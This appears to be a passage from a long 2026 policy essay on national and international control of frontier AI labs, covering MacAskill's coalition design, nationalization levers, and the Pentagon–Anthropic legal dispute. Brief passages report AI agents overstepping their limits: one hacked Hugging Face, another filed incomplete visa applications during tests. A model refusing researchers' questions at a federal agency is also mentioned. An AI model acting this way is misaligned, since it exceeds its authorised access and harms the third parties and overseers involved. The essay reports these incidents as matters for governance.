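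Major decisions, such as when to release a model or its weights and which values to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes. The design leaves open whether this means two-thirds of all equity or only of equity that carries votes, and the partners' protection depends on which it is. If all equity counts, the United States needs another 14.7 points. The other founders together hold 15, so nearly all of them would have to agree unless other countries had bought in. If only voting equity counts and no other country has bought in yet, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, which is enough to take every major decision by itself. The United States would need support from others only after non-founding countries had bought more than 11 points of equity.

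MacAskill's main proposal would solve this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement. Since amending the treaty is itself a major decision, the omission could let the United States rewrite the whole arrangement. Anyone who uses the draft should restore the founders' rule.

The weighting of votes also matters for one of MacAskill's arguments that a coalition is safer than a single democracy. He thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders has an independent 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five do is less than one in a thousand. But this calculation assumes equal votes. When one country has a majority of the votes, its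 leader decides ordinary matters, and the risk there is still 10%. The coalition is safer only where the supermajority requirements or some physical safeguard can stop the largest member.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them between the founders, so that unlocking them would require six founders to agree. He intends these measures partly to prevent the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The partners would have stronger safeguards than Intelsat's members ever had. As in the Corvus example, though, the veto over the weights would fail if anyone had kept an unlocked copy.

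The draft treaty follows Intelsat in starting with an interim arrangement, which permanent terms must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. This deadline may be much too late. In 1964 the Americans agreed to renegotiate later because they expected to be weaker by then, and Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that a leader whose dominance was growing might not agree to this. Five years after AGI, the country with most control over it could be stronger than any country has ever been. A deadline tied to something earlier, such as a set level of AI research automation, would come while the partners could still object. The interim terms should also expire if the talks fail, so that delay hurts the leader as well.

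### MAGIC and other plans

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had earlier proposed going much further at once. Their paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described a single, highly secure international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a threshold, for which they suggested $10^{24}$ FLOP, and would make cloud companies enforce the ban. MacAskill's threshold, from a little over two years later, is a thousand times higher.

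The two plans differ sharply over speed, and also over China's role. MacAskill wants the project to get decisively ahead of everyone and use the lead to slow down when it matters. MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe versions of models no more capable than those that already existed. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project together, perhaps at a neutral site such as Singapore, while MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse China as a founder.

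Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not assess whether any of this is politically feasible, but they sketch how it could begin. The United States and a few other countries, which together host most of the advanced AI work, would impose national bans, turn them into a treaty, and use the treaty to establish MAGIC. This route avoids a period in which one state runs the only frontier project, but the leading countries must stop before they have any assurance that others will.

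*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds an emergency system that would detect a dangerous development, alert officials and shut down training or withdraw a model. Regular drills would measure how long a shutdown takes. The document is dated September 2025 but describes the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 as still to come, so it offers little evidence of how the plan would work today.

Belfield's allied partnership is closer to MacAskill's design, except that MacAskill would give the partners votes. On ordinary matters this difference is smaller than it seems, because the partners could not outvote the United States.

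### Satellites and decisive power

Intelsat never gave one member the means to dominate the others. If the United States had refused to renegotiate in 1969, its partners would have had a worse deal on telephone calls, but they could still have laid cables and eventually launched their own communications satellites. But if a country broke its promises after gaining sole control of superintelligence, its former partners might have no way to respond.

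The rocket was the militarily important technology in the satellite programme, since it could also deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States kept it to itself. The UK Foreign Office's text of the 1964 agreements required contractors to disclose inventions made with Intelsat's money, so that all members could use them in the system free of royalties, but it exempted information about launchers. Europe had no rocket that could send a satellite towards geostationary orbit until Ariane in 1979. From 1965 the White House also prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, which helped to preserve the organisation's near-monopoly. Keeping control of the rockets made it safe for the United States to share the satellites. It is hard to see how anyone could divide AGI in the same way, because a model that can do almost any intellectual work can also do military research.

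Hadshar and MacAskill accept that military uses make an AGI project harder to share, and suggest limiting full access to a few close allies. They also hope that AI might eventually monitor whether anyone was using the shared models for military purposes. But they argue that the enormous gains from AGI should make an agreement easier, because even a small fraction would be very valuable to each country. That seems right about the incentive to sign, but a bigger prize also gives the leader more to gain by taking all of it, and a 2% share is only valuable to a partner if the leader keeps handing it over. Hadshar and MacAskill list how to enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive advantage as an open question, and the kill switches and divided weights of the 2026 design are a first attempt at an answer. Intelsat's history is not evidence of whether they would work, because its members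 never needed anything like them.

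## The case for private labs under government powers

MacAskill's project couldn't start until the US government had the power to stop American companies from training frontier models. Some people think the transfer of control should end roughly there. Several companies would keep their labs and compete with one another, and the government would gain a few specified powers, chiefly to test models, require accident reports and block releases.

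### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined how the main alternative, merging the Western projects, would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

The clearest argument for a merger is that it would end the race among Western labs. Its effect on the race with China is less certain, and Hadshar and Davidson leave the net effect open. Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead, but the project might also slow down without rival Western labs to keep up with, and China might respond by speeding up.

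They also think the effect on security is unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more resources for guarding them. But a large merged project might have just as many components through which an attacker could get in, the government could help secure several labs instead of one, and a merger might provoke bigger attacks sooner.

This may be a little generous to the several labs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government help leaves each of three labs with a 10% chance of losing its weights, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses them is

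$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$$

while a merged project with the same protection would face a 10% chance. The gap is smaller if one weakness, such as a shared supplier, exposes all three labs together. It disappears if the merger attracts attacks that nearly triple the risk.

Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the labs into a single project would do harm by concentrating power. The project would have no Western competitor and would be closer to the US government, and the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI. With several labs, customers refused by one can go to another, and researchers at one lab can look for hidden faults in another's model. It would also be easier for insiders to seize power if they had only one project to capture.

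They find it very unclear whether centralising would be good, but their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They would rather people worked on good versions of both arrangements than pushed for a merger, which they don't regard as inevitable. Someone who thinks rushed development is likely to end in a loss of control over AI could accept most of this and still prefer a merger. Aschenbrenner's point that only two or three developers will be able to afford to build frontier AI is a weaker objection, since many of these checks need only a second lab.

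### Control without ownership

A government can keep several companies in place and still exert control over them. In 2024, analysts used the term "soft nationalization" for the US government gaining increasing control over privately owned labs without taking them over. They described thirteen groups of policy levers, each with mild and severe versions.

For example, the government could start by collecting data on a lab's operations, then station permanent inspectors there, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants. It could require labs to report large training runs, later require permits for them, and finally ban them. Its influence over management could grow from an advisory role to seats on the board and the power to appoint executives. Other powers could cover customers, uses, compute, staff, secrecy, cybersecurity and the containment of models. Some are financial, such as a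 "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions.

The analysts thought full consolidation was unlikely because officials credited private competition with the American lead. Some labs were also part of companies worth more than $1 trillion and closely tied to those companies' other businesses. Nvidia, which supplied about 80% of AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. A takeover on that scale would meet enormous legal and political resistance, and the levers could satisfy most security concerns at lower cost. The analysts were predicting what Washington would do, and they didn't recommend any of the levers.

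The concept of nationalization is broad enough to put incident reporting on the same scale as the appointment of a lab's chief executive, though nobody thinks airlines are nationalized because they have to report accidents. Supporters of private labs want the government to have powers of testing, reporting and blocking, but no board seats or appointments. It may be difficult to limit the government to those powers, because an inspector who finds a serious fault will soon want the power to order a repair.

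### What the labs ask for

By 2026, the labs were asking for some of these powers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a federal framework built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit, report critical safety incidents and secure their unreleased weights.

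CAISI would recommend changes but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make the decision and publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but a government that disliked the rule could defeat it by cutting CAISI's budget. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the proposal would make the superior better informed without giving it formal authority.

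In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went into more detail on 30 November. Under his proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing", and independent evaluators would work inside the labs with "employee-like access", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Authorities would have to follow clear procedures when they blocked a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

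| Question | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the government block a release? | No | Yes |
| Could it block internal training or use? | No, but licensed assessors would examine internal use | Yes |
| Would a lab have to wait before using a new model to improve the next? | No | 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend |
| Could states set stricter frontier safety rules? | No, federal law would override them | Yes, in many areas |
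| Would following the rules remove liability? | Not as a blanket rule | No |

Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary promises fail if a single company backs out. InfoCom reports that he welcomed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence but thought one company's withdrawal would be enough to endanger the public.

Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that had just raised $81 billion on the stock market can afford evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. But Amodei's rules would also restrict Anthropic, and it has already accepted some of the burden. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a six-week delay that Amodei calls substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that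 it has also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the rise as a rebound from the previous week's fall, so it is weak evidence of how investors regard caution.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. They also want shared standards that limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

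OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word of a text before seeing it, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A regulator could check a model's perplexity cheaply. But the labs' figures are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and divides it into units in the same way, and a model that had already seen the text in training would look more capable than it is. Perplexity also misses much of what a model gains from tools and from later training to carry out tasks. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, which seems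 necessary if regulators will use the number to decide what a company may build.

### Vague powers and clear law

Some free-market critics reject much of this movement towards government control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas under nationalization officials would decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals, which is narrower than the term's 2024 meaning. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply generally, so his argument against ownership doesn't rule out a testing law.

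The Cato Institute worries more about the powers the executive branch already claims. It objects that officials can punish an AI company or keep its model off the market without a specific statute, fixed criteria, published reasons or a way to appeal. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". A president could make the same threat, in the name of safety, against a company whose models he considered politically biased.

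Cato says that a company can't challenge such a decision in court if the government hasn't published its reasoning. That is probably too strong, because the company could still bring a constitutional claim, though it would be harder to win without knowing the government's reasons. Still, this kind of unexplained power is a serious problem for the case for private labs. If three labs all need the goodwill of the same few officials, their separate ownership spreads power much less than Hadshar and Davidson hoped. Vague powers could then be worse than private control, since they would give the government great influence over every lab and leave nobody clearly responsible for using it.

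A statute could deal with much of this. For instance, it might let officials block a model immediately for a few weeks, then require them to justify the block to a judge, in closed session if the evidence was secret. Amodei's call for clear procedures is in line with this approach. But federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, and supporters of a law were waiting for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Some of those Democrats want to go further, including Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

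### Inspectors and incident registries

If labs stay in private hands, an international body would have no shared lab to run, but it could inspect the national ones and collect incident reports. In a letter of 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists called for international inspection and incident registries.

The labs have suggested similar arrangements. OpenAI thinks the existing network of AI safety institutes, government testing bodies in several countries, could develop common methods and eventually help governments judge whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. Altman has also proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to Voice&Data's *Sam Altman says AI governance will shape the balance of global power* (2026).

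These bodies would need much less from governments than MacAskill's project would. A registry doesn't have to hold model weights, and an inspector can report a fault without the power to shut down a lab. Governments would therefore find it easier to agree on them, but each country would still decide what to do about a bad report.

A registry's usefulness also depends on how it defines an incident. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording could exclude accidents during training or testing, such as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

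### Can racing companies reassure foreign states?

A foreign government might fear an accident in an American lab, or it might fear what the United States will do with a model that works as intended. Companies in a race can't offer much reassurance about accidents because a cautious lab loses ground to its rivals, as Aschenbrenner noted about security. OpenAI said in its November essay that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. If OpenAI can't tell what its competitors are doing, a foreign government probably can't either.

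A company also cannot make promises on its government's behalf. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the US government's June 2026 order restricting Fable 5 cut off foreign users. Customers' agreements with Anthropic gave them little protection against the order.

Supporters of private labs can reply that foreign states wouldn't have to rely on the companies' word. A law would bind every American lab, evaluators inside the labs would see whether they obeyed it, and a government with the power to block training could make a promise to other countries and enforce it. International inspectors could check the results, which might be easier than inspecting a secret national project, since commercial labs would already have outside auditors and published safety reports.

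This is a good answer to the fear of accidents, provided that the inspectors get real access. It does less to address the fear of American power, because a model could pass every safety test and still help the United States gain a decisive military advantage. OpenAI and Amodei both combine their safety proposals with measures to keep the country ahead. Amodei wants to stop chip shipments to China and Chinese remote access to data centres, and argues that a longer lead would let American labs be more careful. Beijing would have little reason to be reassured unless Washington also accepted limits on how it used the models and let others check them.

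The American lead may be too short for the plan. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Two 90-day waits could use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese labs didn't also wait, so a waiting period in American law would soon need some agreement with China.

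## How a government can take control from a lab

Each of the plans so far needs a government that can take control from a lab, either of the whole company or only of the final decision on a release. The US government can already do more of this than one might expect given that AI legislation has stalled. But a president probably can't take over a lab and run it unless Congress authorises it or the company agrees.

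### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution for such an order, and that Truman had neither. Congress had considered allowing seizures to deal with strikes in 1947 and rejected the idea. Two existing laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them. A president can take over a whole industry if Congress authorizes it, as Woodrow Wilson did with the railways in the First World War.

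Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when acting with Congress's approval, doubtful when Congress was silent, and weakest when acting against its wishes. It is unclear which of these categories the seizure of an AI lab would fall into. A president could argue that Congress has not ruled it out, and judges might defer to him more in a real emergency than they did to Truman over a strike.

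The ruling may also protect a lab less than it protected the steel companies. Truman's government held the mills for almost eight weeks before it lost in court and returned them. In that time a government could copy a lab's weights and code, and a court order to return them wouldn't undo the copying. Running the lab would be harder than copying its files. Sawyer kept the steel companies' presidents in charge of the mills as managers for the government, and a hurried seizure of a lab would probably also depend on its existing staff.

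### Six legal routes

The Defense Production Act of 1950 was one of the laws that Truman declined to use. Congress let its seizure power lapse in 1953, so Spencer Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the AI companies under the Act would need new legislation. The Act still lets a president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them ahead of other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act could therefore give the government priority access to a lab's models and perhaps to its compute.

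It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to remove a lab's conditions of use. Under Commerce Department regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply what was ordered. A lab could argue that its usage policy is a regular term of sale. It would have a stronger argument against an order to retrain a model without its refusals, since the retrained model would be a new product. But the department can tell a company to accept an order anyway, so a court would probably have to settle the question.

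Export controls give the US government part of the authority over whether a lab releases a model. It can require a licence before a company gives controlled technology to foreigners, including foreigners inside the United States. A lab with foreign customers and foreign engineers may then have to withdraw a model altogether. The government can use this power to stop a release but not to order one. Companies have difficulty challenging these decisions because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from most of the court review that ordinarily applies to government agencies. This partly supports the Cato Institute's complaint that companies have nowhere to appeal.

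Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it designates a supply-chain risk. Congress passed one in 2010 and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. A designation takes customers away from a lab, which may or may not persuade it to give something up, but doesn't itself transfer any control over the lab. Government lawyers conceded in court that a designation under the 2010 law doesn't stop military contractors from using the company's models in their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

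Procurement terms let a government decide how it may use the copy of a model it buys, but the company can refuse to sign them.

An equity stake gives a government a claim on a lab's profits and sometimes voting rights. The US government can get shares by agreement, as it did in 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. To get them without the company's consent, it would need a law such as the one Senator Sanders has proposed.

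Finally, the government could buy a lab with money from Congress or take it under a new statute. The Fifth Amendment entitles owners whose property is taken to just compensation, which normally means market value. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a lab could probably claim for its weights and unpublished methods as well as its buildings. The price would be hard to set, because much of a lab's value depends on what the government lets it sell. If officials had already blocked its best model, the owners would want to be paid what the lab was worth before the block. Of these routes, only a purchase or taking could transfer title, weights, code and compute together, though the researchers could still resign.

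### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The main confrontation of 2026 involved several of these powers at once. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic's rules against certain uses existed only in the contract. In most respects, then, the government effectively controlled its own copy before the dispute began, though it had no say in how Anthropic trained the model.

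In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it thought existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. In January, Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

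At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and on 3 March the Pentagon designated it under both supply-chain laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the four-page justification, was still negotiating on 4 March, when he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

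Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim about the separation of powers, the principle behind the steel ruling, so the company's win did not extend that ruling to AI.

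On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a bad motive, and that it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

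The courts seem to have drawn different conclusions from the same events. The appeals court relied partly on an incident at an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Lin described what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

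In April, the appeals court had already deferred to the Pentagon by refusing to suspend the designation during the case. It called the likely harm to Anthropic "relatively contained" and did not want judges managing military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Supreme Court did not defer to Truman in 1952, but he was taking property rather than choosing what to buy.

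Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a military mission can't safely depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to change suppliers, but not obviously a reason to stop every contractor from trading with the old one. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply well beyond Anthropic, because other labs train their models to refuse some requests too.

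Still, the Pentagon did not gain control over Anthropic. Anthropic kept its restrictions, and the Pentagon planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*). Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on that use of the Act. The designation case is also unfinished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

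### June 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that invites labs to give the government early access to new models. He had postponed a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. The final version doesn't require labs to get a licence or permission for new models (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

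The government uses classified tests to decide which models the order covers. It can then examine a model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* places this examination before the developer shares the model with its trusted partners, so the wait before a public release could be longer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the scheme as a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The Cairo Review cites reports that several executives already believed the government expected early access and constant consultation, regardless of what the order required.

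The same week, news broke that officials had discussed taking shares in the labs. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns would fund public purposes such as dividends for American households. According to reporting summarised in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026), Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Trump said he had spoken to all the companies about making the public a partner. Sacks warned that public ownership would speed up a fusion of companies and government, and that officials could use a government-run AI to enforce political conformity. The talks were mainly about profits, but Sanders wanted his public stake to let the government block corporate decisions that could harm Americans.

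On 12 June the US government moved from requests to an order, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

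Accounts of the reason for the shutdown conflict. Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review says there may be classified evidence that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but doubts that this was the main reason. A ban on foreigners is an odd response to the flaw, because an American criminal could exploit it just as easily. The ban makes more sense if officials were worried about foreign governments, or if export law was the quickest power they could use. Without the government's evidence, it is impossible to tell whether the shutdown was proportionate.

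Officials took two leading models off the market for nineteen days by sending a letter. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The Accord, the task force and the new Congress

The next steps again relied on consent. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

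Five days later he created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hegseth is a member, and Michael is one of three vice chairs. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day deadline that expires on 12 February 2027. According to the Hindustan Times, its report will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation.

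The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its most concrete project is a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which Michael will build. Clayton said the group is considering making these reports mandatory. He cited the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Michael's role also shows the problem with vague powers, because labs may have to send their most embarrassing information to the official who wrote the case for blacklisting Anthropic.

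Congress could give all this a firmer legal basis, but probably not over the president's objection. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need eleven Republican senators and as many as forty Republican representatives.

Wiblin thinks Congress can still do a lot. It could pass popular measures, such as requiring labs to secure their weights before training more powerful models. It could also add money for CAISI to a spending bill that Trump can't easily veto, hold up nominees, and make lab staff testify under oath. These measures would mostly give the government more information and better security. A few members have considered going much further. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has a draft bill that mentions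 "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, although The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

### The Cairo Review's four stages

The Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow in stages. The government first gains visibility, through reports, tests and disclosure of compute. It then moves to conditional permission, with a say in which training runs and releases go ahead and who gets access. The third stage is operational integration, in which labs do classified development, officials direct some of the labs' capacity, and the military comes to depend on them. A takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or a crisis occurs.

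| Stage | Events up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory reporting under President Biden's 2023 order; voluntary tests by CAISI; the 30-day window; the Accord |
| Conditional permission | The Fable 5 directive; White House decisions on which companies could use new models |
| Operational integration | Claude Gov; OpenAI's model at Los Alamos; Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency |
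| Takeover | None |

The events did not happen in this order. Claude was already in defense and intelligence systems in 2024, two years before the government blocked a release. The government also used legal force over Fable 5 while its early access to models was still formally voluntary. The stages therefore work better as different kinds of control than as successive steps, and a government that has the third kind isn't necessarily close to gaining the fourth.

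Conditions that might lead a government to take over a lab include a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos came close to meeting the first condition, and the Pentagon has at least begun to depend on AI. But the Pentagon could remove Claude because other labs were willing to supply the military. A government has less reason to seize a particular company when its military depends on AI in general than when it depends on one lab.

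### State steering in China

The Chinese government has less need to seize a lab because it can already direct its work. According to The Cairo Review, it can influence companies through Communist Party channels, security reviews, data rules and model registration. It can also decide who gets state compute and which models state-owned companies buy. These powers let officials encourage particular work as well as stop it, whereas the US government's strongest moves in 2026 were bans and exclusions.

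Seizing a Chinese lab could also damage what the state wants to use, because these labs depend on engineers who could work elsewhere, commercial customers and open research. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent and improving pay. The state is instead building capacity outside the labs. Its agency for state-owned enterprises is pushing those companies to expand computing capacity and support open-source work, and the government plans to buy and lease compute and to evaluate models. The main risk of this approach may be that state controls gradually become so heavy that the labs fall behind.

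Beijing might take harder measures if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance or a model caused serious social instability. A crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough or Chinese labs' use of overseas data centres beyond the state's reach could have the same effect. Even then, according to The Cairo Review, tighter licensing and direct instructions would probably come before any change of ownership.

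This is one publication's interpretation, mostly of official policy, and no Chinese court has published an account like Lin's of how officials and a lab dealt with each other. The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while American officials have accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of helping the military. A lab steered by the state may look privately owned in company records even when the state makes the important decisions.

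### What has moved in the United States

By late November 2026, the US government had working copies of some models and could run them without the labs' day-to-day involvement. The labs kept the originals, the training code and data, the means to build successors, and nearly all the staff. The labs and their commercial partners kept the compute. Legal title had not changed hands and, as far as is publicly known, neither had the claim on profits.

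The government had gained more control over releases than over any other part of a lab's work. It had stopped one lab's models for nineteen days and was deciding who could use other models. But this was mostly a power to block. The government could keep a model from foreigners, but it had not established that it could make a lab train a different one, stop work on a successor or hand over its original weights. A government would need a lab's consent or a new law to put the lab's models and researchers into an international project.

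## Does nationalizing first make international control easier or harder?

A government that already owned its labs could promise their models to an international project and deliver them without buying out shareholders or waiting for a board to approve. This is the main reason to think that nationalizing first makes international control easier. Other countries would also know whom to blame if the promised models, chips or researchers never arrived.

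The opposite argument is that ownership gives a government new reasons to keep control. Once a lab works for the military, its methods become state secrets, and staff can go to prison for discussing them with foreigners. New agencies form whose budgets and staff careers depend on the project. Rivals see a secret government laboratory, assume it is building a weapon, and start a project of their own.

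The United States faced this choice with atomic energy. By the end of 1945, its government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, and influential officials were seriously considering giving up the monopoly. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined the episode for lessons about later technologies. They warn that it is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so the reasons behind each decision are more informative than the eventual failure of international control.

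### A pact with Britain and a warning from Bohr

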